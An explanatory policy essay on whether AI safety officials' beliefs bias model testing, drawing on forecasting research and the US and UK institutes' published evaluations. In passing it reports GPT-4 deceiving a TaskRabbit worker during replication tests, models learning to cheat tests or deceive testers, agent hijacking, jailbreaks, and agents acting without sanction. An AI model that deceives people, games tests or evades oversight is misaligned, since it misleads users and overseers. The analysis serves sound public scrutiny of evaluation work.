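Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, offers a rough test of whether disagreement about timing leads to disagreement about policy. He brought together two people who disagree about timing, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They agreed more than he had expected.

Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. They differ mainly over whether AI can speed up AI research without a matching increase in computing power. If it can, each generation of models would use the available computers more efficiently to design the next one, and years of progress might take months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence that AI can do this.

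Erdil and Kokotajlo both think that even a 20% chance of catastrophe is high enough to require a serious plan, which they say nobody has. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need China's signature on a treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, because he doesn't expect that outcome if people act.

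Their difference over timing therefore divides them on a pause, the most drastic policy, but hardly at all on preparing for one. Even their dispute over a pause may have another cause, since they also disagree about how well powerful AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. In a safety body, they could probably agree on an emergency plan but disagree about when to use it.

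### Two officials and one test

Officials with different expectations will also get new evidence about particular models, and good evidence can lead them to the same decision. Suppose two officials, Nadia and Owen, have to decide whether a company may release a new model. They call it dangerous if it would let an amateur hacker shut down a power grid. Before any test, Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and Owen thinks the chance is 1%. Each would hold back the release if they thought the chance was above 10%.

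A strong test flags 80% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones, so a positive result is 20 times as likely if the model is dangerous. Each official therefore multiplies their odds of danger by 20 after a positive result. Nadia's odds rise from 1:4 to 20:4, or 83%, and Owen's rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or 17%. A weak test flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so a positive result is only three times as likely if the model is dangerous.

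| Evidence | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20%, hold | 1%, release |
| Strong test, positive | 83%, hold | 17%, hold |
| Strong test, negative | 5%, release | 0.2%, release |
| Weak test, positive | 43%, hold | 3%, release |
| Weak test, negative | 11%, hold | 0.5%, release |

Nadia and Owen agree on whether to release the model whatever the result of the strong test. But after the weak test, Nadia holds the model and Owen releases it regardless of the result. The decision then depends on which of them has the job, as critics of these appointments fear.

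A positive result on the strong test widens the gap between their estimates to 66 percentage points, just as the July break-in widened it. But both estimates are then above 10%, so they act alike. For Owen to reach 10%, a positive result has to be at least eleven times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. For Nadia to drop below 10%, a negative result has to be less than half as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. A government that bought tests this good would have much less reason to care which of the two it hired.

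The 10% threshold matters as much as the starting points. If Owen thought a blackout harmful enough to hold a model at a 2% risk, he would hold this one after a positive result on the weak test, as Nadia does. Someone with a low estimate and a low threshold can be stricter than someone with a high estimate and a high threshold, which is roughly how Casper and Amodei differ.

Nadia's 20% is also an estimate for one model and one kind of damage, not for an AI catastrophe. As Martha's example showed, someone can give a high estimate for AI as a whole and a tiny one for any single model. Owen might think human extinction is far more likely than Nadia does and still worry less about this model's hacking skills.

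Strong tests are easier to build for some dangers than for others. A tester can see whether a model breaks into a copy of a power company's network, but it is much harder to learn whether a model would try to escape human control. Christiano argued in his 2026 lectures that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a model that passes a test could be either safe or good at deceiving testers. An official's prior estimate of the risk will therefore matter most in tests for loss of control.

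Even an excellent test of today's models would leave most of the wider disagreement unresolved. Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their estimates for 2100 closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Officials who have to agree on releases don't need to agree about 2100, so they can work together despite the remaining gap.

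### How a person reasons

Where the tests are weak, a government depends on its officials' judgement. The best-known research on expert judgement suggests that experts' opinions are a poor guide to how good their judgement is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for forecasts about politics and economics over nearly two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Most of them did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Their accuracy depended little on whether they were on the left or the right, or were optimists or pessimists.

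Their style of reasoning made more difference. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many and readily admit exceptions. The foxes made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialism, which is a reason to be wary of such forecasts from people who have spent their careers either working on AI takeover or dismissing it.

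Tetlock also asked experts to say in advance how much a given event should change their minds, then checked whether it did. Foxes came closer to changing their minds as much as they had said they should. An interviewer for a safety body could adapt this by asking candidates which test results would lead them to hold back a model, and which would persuade them to release one they had been worried about. A candidate who can't answer the second question is a risk whatever their estimate, and so is a candidate at 1% who can't answer the first. Christiano's public admission that he got the speed of AI progress wrong counts in his favour, but the correction made him more alarmed, so it is weaker evidence of openness than a correction he found unwelcome would be.

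Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and guide robots through simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. People can check both predictions by the start of 2028, though one year's results are too small a test to show who is the better forecaster.

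Forecasting records are limited evidence of how well someone judges long-term risks. In a six-year online competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Tetlock and his colleagues found that experts were much less accurate when forecasting 25 years ahead than two years or less, though they could still beat simple extrapolation on some subjects. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) accepts that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risks, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. It proposes measuring other parts of judgement as well as accuracy.

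Officials also need more than accurate forecasts. A superb forecaster may not know how to write a rule or how a three-month delay would affect a hospital. And imagining detailed scenarios can mislead foxes. When Tetlock asked experts to do this, the foxes found so many scenarios plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Staff at a safety body spend much of their time imagining how a model might cause a disaster, so even the most open-minded should check that their probabilities don't add up to more than 100%.

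## What the safety bodies did under such leaders

Officials can still run a biased test even if their probabilities add up correctly. Critics of Christiano and Hogarth expected either that a frightened tester would see danger in ordinary results or that work on speculative risks would use up a budget meant for measurable ones. Supporters expected better tests and earlier warnings. There are now several years of published results to compare with those expectations, starting with a test from before either man worked in government.

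### The GPT-4 test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Christiano ran. ARC tested whether the model could keep itself running and spread without human help. Its testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

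The tasks included tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its own traces and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC judged GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the model tended to make things up and often failed to carry out its complicated plans.

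Most people who have heard of this test remember one episode, in which GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* points out from the full technical report that a human tester had suggested and arranged much of the exchange, though media reports presented it as a chilling sign of a machine acting by itself. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but not that it could act alone. Critics who fear that worried testers spread alarm can fairly point to how widely the anecdote circulated, though ARC's verdict was reassuring.

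The conclusion was also provisional. ARC could not train the model further for the tasks, which might have improved its performance. It also never tested the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. These gaps were real, and any tester should have mentioned them, though one who expected a catastrophe would naturally stress them.

ARC's testing team, by then independent under the name METR, published a fuller study later that year with Christiano as a co-author. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents and looked for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. They wanted to measure this ability early because, they argued, once a system has it, limiting what else the system can do may become much harder.

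OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) later reported a similar result. GPT-4o, a newer model, failed at such tasks in all 100 trials, although it completed some of the intermediate steps. One task, much like one of ARC's, was to load an open-source language model onto a cloud account. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer, but its result is more credible because a group with the opposite leaning had reached a similar one.

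ARC's finding on GPT-4 is good evidence that people who fear AI takeover can report that a model isn't capable of it. But it isn't a severe test of their honesty. Bias mostly affects results that could go either way, and GPT-4 was so far from succeeding that ARC would have struggled to claim otherwise.

### What the US institute published

Christiano next tested models for the government. Under Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. In November 2024, the US and UK institutes released the first public result, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

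| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% solved |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% solved |

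In the top row, the new model solved 13 challenges and the better of its rivals solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences like this might be within the margin of error. In biology, the US testers found that the model did about as well as its rivals on multiple-choice questions and mostly did much worse than human experts. When the testers gave the model specialist software, it sometimes beat the experts.

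The worst finding was that both institutes got past the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Both noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems. This is an ordinary security problem that testers would want to report whatever they believed about the risk of extinction. The institutes called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

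US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a similar exercise they ran the next month. In both cases, it is easier to see that the feared distortion didn't occur than that the supporters' promised benefit did. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released Claude, but their summary doesn't mention any resulting changes by the company.

NIST's running list of the institute's work gives a rough idea of its priorities. It has 21 entries, from draft guidance in 2024 for developers on how to stop people misusing models to an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Other entries cover the statistics of AI evaluations, ways to monitor models after release, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of federal purchasing, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. None of the short descriptions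 mentions extinction, takeover or loss of control.

The published work doesn't support the fear that speculative risks would crowd out measurable ones. If anything, supporters who wanted Christiano there to prepare for an AI takeover have more reason to be disappointed. The 2024 tests closest to their concern were those on AI development, because a model that can improve other models could speed up progress beyond people's ability to control it.

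This doesn't prove that Christiano set his fears aside. The department had told him to concentrate on national security, so anyone in his job might have produced much the same list. The list is also incomplete, and it leaves out any work that staff didn't publish.

Two lines of work suggest that the institute took measurement seriously. The first concerns "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it does something harmful. The institute, called CAISI from June 2025, concluded from its first experiments that testers must keep devising new attacks, because a system that resists the known ones may still fail against others.

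The other concerns cheating by agents, which can sometimes use software tools to pass a test without solving the problem as intended. CAISI built a tool to search its old test records for this. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so removing it will often make results less frightening. A body that wanted to exaggerate the danger would have had little reason to look for cheating.

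The clearest change in emphasis came with the change of government. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the renamed institute to look into "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). All the model evaluations dated after 2024 in NIST's list are of Chinese models.

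Some of CAISI's findings were plainly about security. It reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than those based on leading American models. But it also announced that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. That may interest buyers, but price doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Later in 2025, CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

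Those findings may all be correct, but they are also what one would expect from a body whose government wanted to show that American AI was ahead. The institute published them while its head of safety was a man famous for his fear of AI takeover. If anything pulled the institute's public work away from pure safety testing, it was the rivalry with China.

### Staff departures

The most concrete harm anyone predicted from Christiano's appointment was the resignations reportedly threatened in 2024, but no named scientist is known to have left because of the appointment. The recorded departures and threatened cuts have other explanations or no known explanation.

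Kelly announced her departure in February 2025, just over two weeks after Trump took office and a year after she was appointed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction open. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left to run the American National Standards Institute. Such changes are common when a new party takes over.

The planned NIST cuts reported later that month were a much bigger threat. They targeted staff on probation, typically those in their first year. Meyer notes that this included most people at the institute. Christiano had been there for ten months. The cuts would also have hit NIST's semiconductor programme, so they had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of AI.

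It is unclear how many of the institute's staff eventually lost their jobs. The institute survived, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role "more or less the same" after the renaming. By then it had begun working informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test models for hacking skills and for the ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Johnson.

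### The British institute's record

UK AISI published more than its American counterpart, and more of what it published was alarming. The institute's chair had written an essay about "God-like AI" and its chief scientist wanted a slowdown, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the alarming results reflected the models or the views of the staff.

Its hacking tests are the best place to check, because success is fairly easy to define. In "The Last Ones", a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. A human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI has run the test on a series of models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first to complete the attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used the test together for their *UK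 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table combines the two sets of results.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 11 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None (Mythos Preview was the first to succeed) |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

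These results are worrying, but the institutes also reported the failures and the tests' limits. Mythos Preview failed in seven of its ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end. Kimi K3's single success therefore showed that it could attack small, poorly defended networks when told to and given a way in. Testers who wanted to frighten people could have reported only the successes.

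ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, put American models first, Kimi K3 second and GLM-5.2 third, the same order as in "The Last Ones". Neither institute designed it. It measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. At the hardest stage, running code of the attacker's choice, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models succeeded on an average of 20.

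UK AISI found the same trend in a second company's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The gap between the first two could easily be chance. The institute had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, possibly because it used a different set of tasks, so differences of a few points aren't reliable.

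The AI Security Institute also published an incident report on the unsanctioned actions its agents took during the July 2026 hacking tests. The episode supports fears about AI agents, which gave the staff one reason to publish the report, but it was also embarrassing because the institute had failed to contain its own test.

Full replication, in which an outside laboratory repeats a government test from scratch, is rare. The nearest example is from October and November 2024, when US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute each ran the same three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose benchmarks that were probably already too easy, and their experts met every week. This was useful practice but is weak evidence of whether the US and UK institutes' more alarming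 findings would hold up. Those two institutes also separately got past Claude's safeguards, which is better evidence because each used its own selection of jailbreaks.

Nobody seems to have seriously challenged, in public, the accuracy of any of the government findings described here. That is mildly reassuring about the leaders' influence, though few outsiders have the access they would need to do so. Outsiders can check a test on a public benchmark far more easily than one on privately developed tasks or on a model that nobody else has seen yet.

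### The US institute in late 2026

In May 2026 the US institute still seemed to be growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted the institute's new director, Chris Fall, on the need for "independent, rigorous measurement science" and on agreements with more companies. The same month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

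Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told the institute in June to pause its public reports on models while they put Trump's new executive order into effect. The executive order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, as the Office of Senator Budd explained in a letter asking for publication to continue.

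It is sensible to withhold details of how a model breaks into networks, because they could help criminals, but an order to pause all public reports on models goes much further. Budd sent his letter in June, and in August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped. The institute still wasn't publishing in November, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The institute did not stop publishing entirely. The joint report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the American ones, appeared on NIST's website on 23 July, several weeks after the reported order, and the institutes updated it in August. The institute published no assessments of new American models during this period.

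By November the institute still had its small budget and an acting director, and its staff reportedly answered informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the institute more attention and money. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but with so little published, outsiders would struggle to spot one.

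The British body's record is hard to credit to its worried leaders alone, because the two institutes worked under different conditions. UK AISI had about eight times the money and a prime minister who listened to it. The American institute lost much of its public role because of decisions made higher in government, during the brief tenure of a director with no known estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Transformer comes close to a fairer comparison by looking at how each government uses its institute, and it argues that American testing has little influence over what happens to models.

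Fall's three months are the closest thing to a control, but a poor one. To isolate the effect of a leader's beliefs, a researcher would need several institutes with similar budgets and instructions, some run by people who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and others by people who put it at 1%. There are only two institutes to compare, and neither leader acted alone. Christiano ranked below Kelly, Hogarth chaired a body whose scientists ran the tests, and dozens of staff contributed to the results. No large distortion is visible in the published work, but a small one, or one in unpublished work, could easily have gone unnoticed.

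### How allegiance can bias a result

The best evidence on how small distortions arise comes from courtrooms. Lawyers hire psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and researchers noticed that experts hired by opposing sides tended to give the same offender different scores. The lawyers may have picked experts who already agreed with them, or the experts may have shifted their scores to favour the side paying them.

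Daniel Murrie and colleagues separated these explanations in a 2013 experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, using two common scoring systems. Some were led to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. No lawyer had chosen the experts, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the side they thought they were working for.

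Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group (a Cohen's *d* of 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, this means about 80% of the prosecution's experts scored an offender above the defence's average, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

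The experts mostly couldn't see this bias in themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, when Murrie's team sent participants their scores after the study and asked who was most vulnerable to such bias, the participants typically named people unlike themselves. Asking a candidate for a safety body "Can you be objective?" will therefore reveal very little, even if the candidate sincerely says yes.

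AI testers make many similar judgements. They decide whether a half-correct answer about a virus counts as dangerous help, whether an agent that copied a file was trying to escape or made a mistake, and how many prompts to try before giving up. A small bias in each choice could add up to a misleading result even if nobody lies.

The comparison is limited, though, because Murrie and colleagues changed whom the experts thought they were working for, whereas critics of Christiano worry about what he believes. A strong belief may well bias scores in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show that it does, or by how much. The experiment applies more directly to an institute that answers to a White House keen on American AI, a British body that relies on companies' goodwill for access, or a company that grades its own model. By that reasoning, the reporting arrangements of late 2026 deserve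 at least as much suspicion as anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Allegiance can affect some tests more than others. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* covers later work suggesting, as its title indicates, that allegiance has more influence when evidence is weak. A model either takes over the simulated network or doesn't, so a tester's hopes can hardly change the score. Tests for loss of control rely far more on interpretation, and worried specialists are most likely to work on those tests.

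The institutes already use several practices that would reduce this kind of bias, even where they adopted them for other reasons. In the 2024 test of Claude, another AI model usually graded the answers, and people who knew the correct answers checked the grades. The accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the American grader's instructions for the safeguard tests, so outsiders can check the wording for bias.

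UK AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool is meant to save computing time, but such a stopping rule also makes it harder for a tester to continue until something alarming turns up, or to quit after reassuring early results.

In court, the other side's lawyer cross-examines experts about how they reached a score. An AI institute could get much of the same benefit by giving the records of a test to a second team that doesn't know the first team's scores or whose model was tested. If the two teams disagree widely, the result depends too much on who was scoring. Scientists at a company that makes rival models could also look for flaws in the scoring, although they would have an allegiance of their own. These checks work better when the institute publishes its methods, so the American institute's silence matters more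 than the loss of a few reports.

As a last resort, a safety body can keep someone with a conflict of interest away from the work. When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the foundation said that as an adviser to the US institute he would stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. This removes most of the conflict of interest over OpenAI's models, and nobody can fairly blame or credit him for tests the institute has run since. But the institute is short of senior staff, and the arrangement keeps its best-known tester out of its testing.

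## Whether the official should share the government's view of the risk

Keeping Christiano away from OpenAI's models deals with a conflict of interest, but that kind of arrangement can't settle a disagreement between an official and the president who employs them. If the president thinks the danger from AI is small and the head of the safety body thinks it is large, one of them has to give way. Some people think a government should avoid this problem by appointing only people who share its view.

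Those who think the official should share the government's view argue that voters can remove a president or punish his party in Congress, but can't vote out the head of a testing laboratory. If a president campaigns on light regulation and wins, an official who delays the release of models because she fears a catastrophe is overruling the voters, even if she is right about the danger. On this view, she should persuade the president or resign.

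The argument that an official should share the government's view is strong for one who can block a model and much weaker for one who tests it and leaves the decision to the president. The argument is also about obedience more than belief, since civil servants routinely carry out policies they think mistaken. Christiano served under Trump without any public dispute. The best reply is that no set of orders covers every case, so officials sometimes use their own judgement, as the invented Nadia and Owen did when their test was weak.

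Choosing an official who shares the government's view of the risk doesn't always favour candidates who are less worried. Andy Burnham has made control of AI a priority, so in London a candidate who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might disagree with the government.

### Sacks and Clayton

Trump has mostly chosen advisers who agree with him. In December 2024 he picked David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) names Sacks, Trump and Senator Ted Cruz as people who have argued that regulation could make America lose its lead.

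Sacks left that job in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. When the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR treats this as support for their warnings. It also fits his opposition to regulation, because a company that can slow down by itself doesn't need a law forcing it to. He still has a say in how the government judges the danger, since his council will run a study of AI's risks for the Super Intelligence Force, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

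Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September, a few weeks before Trump named him, he told CNBC that other countries would keep developing AI during a pause. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said. So Trump knew before appointing Clayton that they both opposed a pause, the most drastic policy, as people who want the official to share the government's view recommend.

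Clayton wants some rules. In October he said Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. He holds companies responsible for what their products do, and the Force is considering whether to make them report such incidents. In the same interview he said the government shouldn't hold developers back. He doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and his policy would suit a wide range of estimates.

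Some observers doubt that the adviser's views matter much. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, described the plan to appoint an AI adviser as an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad press, though she wrote before Trump chose Clayton.

The government's view can also be hard to identify. In June 2026, after the export controls on Anthropic's models, national cyber director Sean Cairncross reportedly thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* attributes this account to unnamed sources, and the White House insisted the two men were working closely together. If the account is right, the administration had no single view that month for an official to share.

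### What the public wants

If an official should share the voters' view of the risk instead of the president's, polls are the obvious guide. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from late September by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partner. Almost the same share of people in each survey said that AI was moving too fast, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two.

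The table also includes survey results on rules from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Question | Source and date of the poll (2026) | Most common answer | Opposite or rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 63% too quick | 2% too slow |
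| Pace of AI | Labow, September | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| How much the government has done to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July | 68% too little | 8% too much |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight, June | 80% in favour | Not given |
| Compulsory safety standards or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 78% standards | 8% no regulation |
| Compulsory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | AI Policy Institute, June | 66% standards | 21% ban |

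The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and its question described the standards as preventing AI from making bioweapons or escaping human control, which few people would oppose. But Gallup found something similar when its question mentioned a drawback. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed AI development, while 9% put speed first.

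Many of Trump's own voters presumably share this view. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Annenberg found that 58% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

Few people want to stop AI, though. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans would rather slow it down, and most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. It is hard to do both, and people's answers depend on which trade-off the pollster offers. Swartz found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question mentioned that America might lose its lead to China. Voters in a Fox News (2026) poll split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI policy with other countries.

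None of these results shows that the public agrees with a 20% estimate. People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. A Minnesota truck driver in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, although he also mentioned *The Terminator*. About eight in ten people in that poll rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

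### Whose view the official would represent

The public appears to want AI companies to slow down under compulsory rules, without a ban. Clayton is more relaxed than that, while Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed is stricter. Freedom Bunker quotes El-Sayed as demanding a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum". An official who shared Clayton's view would agree with the president, but not with most voters, about how fast AI should develop.

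A worried official could cite polls to reject the charge that her views are undemocratic. But she couldn't fairly claim that polls entitle her to defy the president, because she would be choosing which ones to follow and could find support for most of what she already wanted to do. For example, when the AI Policy Institute asked people whether to ban a local data centre, 57% preferred a ban to a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to one with safeguards.

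The midterm elections don't settle the matter. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against Trump's party, so few people can have voted mainly on it. Although 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do better, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly.

Elected leaders should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values on which voters' wishes count. Officials should estimate how large the risk is, because that is a factual question and winning an election doesn't make a leader right about it. A president can then insist that an official hold back only models whose risk exceeds the level the president has chosen, but has much less reason to insist that the official agree about how risky a model is. In practice, governments rarely state an acceptable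 risk in numbers, so the official often chooses that level too.

### The ally principle

Political scientists have studied this problem for decades as one of delegation, in which one person (the principal) hands a decision to another (the agent) who knows more. They usually start from the "ally principle", under which the principal should pick the agent whose goals are closest to their own. For example, if a friend orders for everyone at a restaurant only she has been to, it helps if she likes the same food as the others.

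A simple model shows how much disagreement a minister should accept. Suppose she has to decide how many weeks of testing a new AI system needs. The right number differs from her best guess by an amount that averages zero and has a variance of σ². If her loss is the square of the error in weeks, her average loss from deciding alone is σ². An official who studies the system will learn the right number but always add *b* weeks, because he is more cautious than she is. If she delegates to him, her loss is *b*². She should therefore delegate whenever *b* is smaller than σ.

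If her guesses are typically wrong by four weeks, her loss from deciding alone is 16. If she delegates, her loss is 4 with an official who adds two weeks and 25 with one who adds five, in which case she would do better to guess. The ally principle holds, since a smaller *b* is always better if nothing else changes. But the less she knows, the more disagreement is worth tolerating, and elected leaders usually know very little about frontier models.

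Officials often become experts only if they want to learn. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled a legislature that employs both zealots, who care about policy, and slackers, who don't. Becoming an expert takes effort, and the only reward the legislature can offer is discretion over policy, which matters only to zealots.

In the testing example, suppose learning takes an official effort *c* and he gives the outcome weight *w*. If he has the power to decide, he will learn when *w*σ² exceeds *c*. A slacker's *w* is zero, so he never learns, and the minister loses 16, the same as if she had guessed. With a zealot who adds two weeks, her loss is only 4. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can get expertise only by accepting a bureaucracy with policy views of its own. In their model, experts also need secure jobs and real control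 over policy.

The model supports hiring people who care about AI risk, but not necessarily those with the highest estimates of it. It only partly fits the actual safety bodies. UK AISI has attracted many technical staff without giving them formal power, so some experts evidently accept influence or interesting work instead.

The economist Canice Prendergast argued in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that a government should want biased officials when it relies on their motivation, but that the best direction of bias depends on the job. Officials should favour the people they deal with if those people want roughly what society wants, as most patients do. A less sympathetic official will usually do better with people who want a favourable decision whether or not they deserve it, such as tax evaders.

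A company seeking approval for a model wants to release it but doesn't want a disaster. The more its wish to release outweighs its fear of disaster, the stronger the case for a sceptical tester. Prendergast also warned that such jobs tend to attract both the people the government most wants and those it least wants. A safety body might attract careful sceptics of the companies as well as people hoping for a job with them, so the government can't rely on applicants to select themselves.

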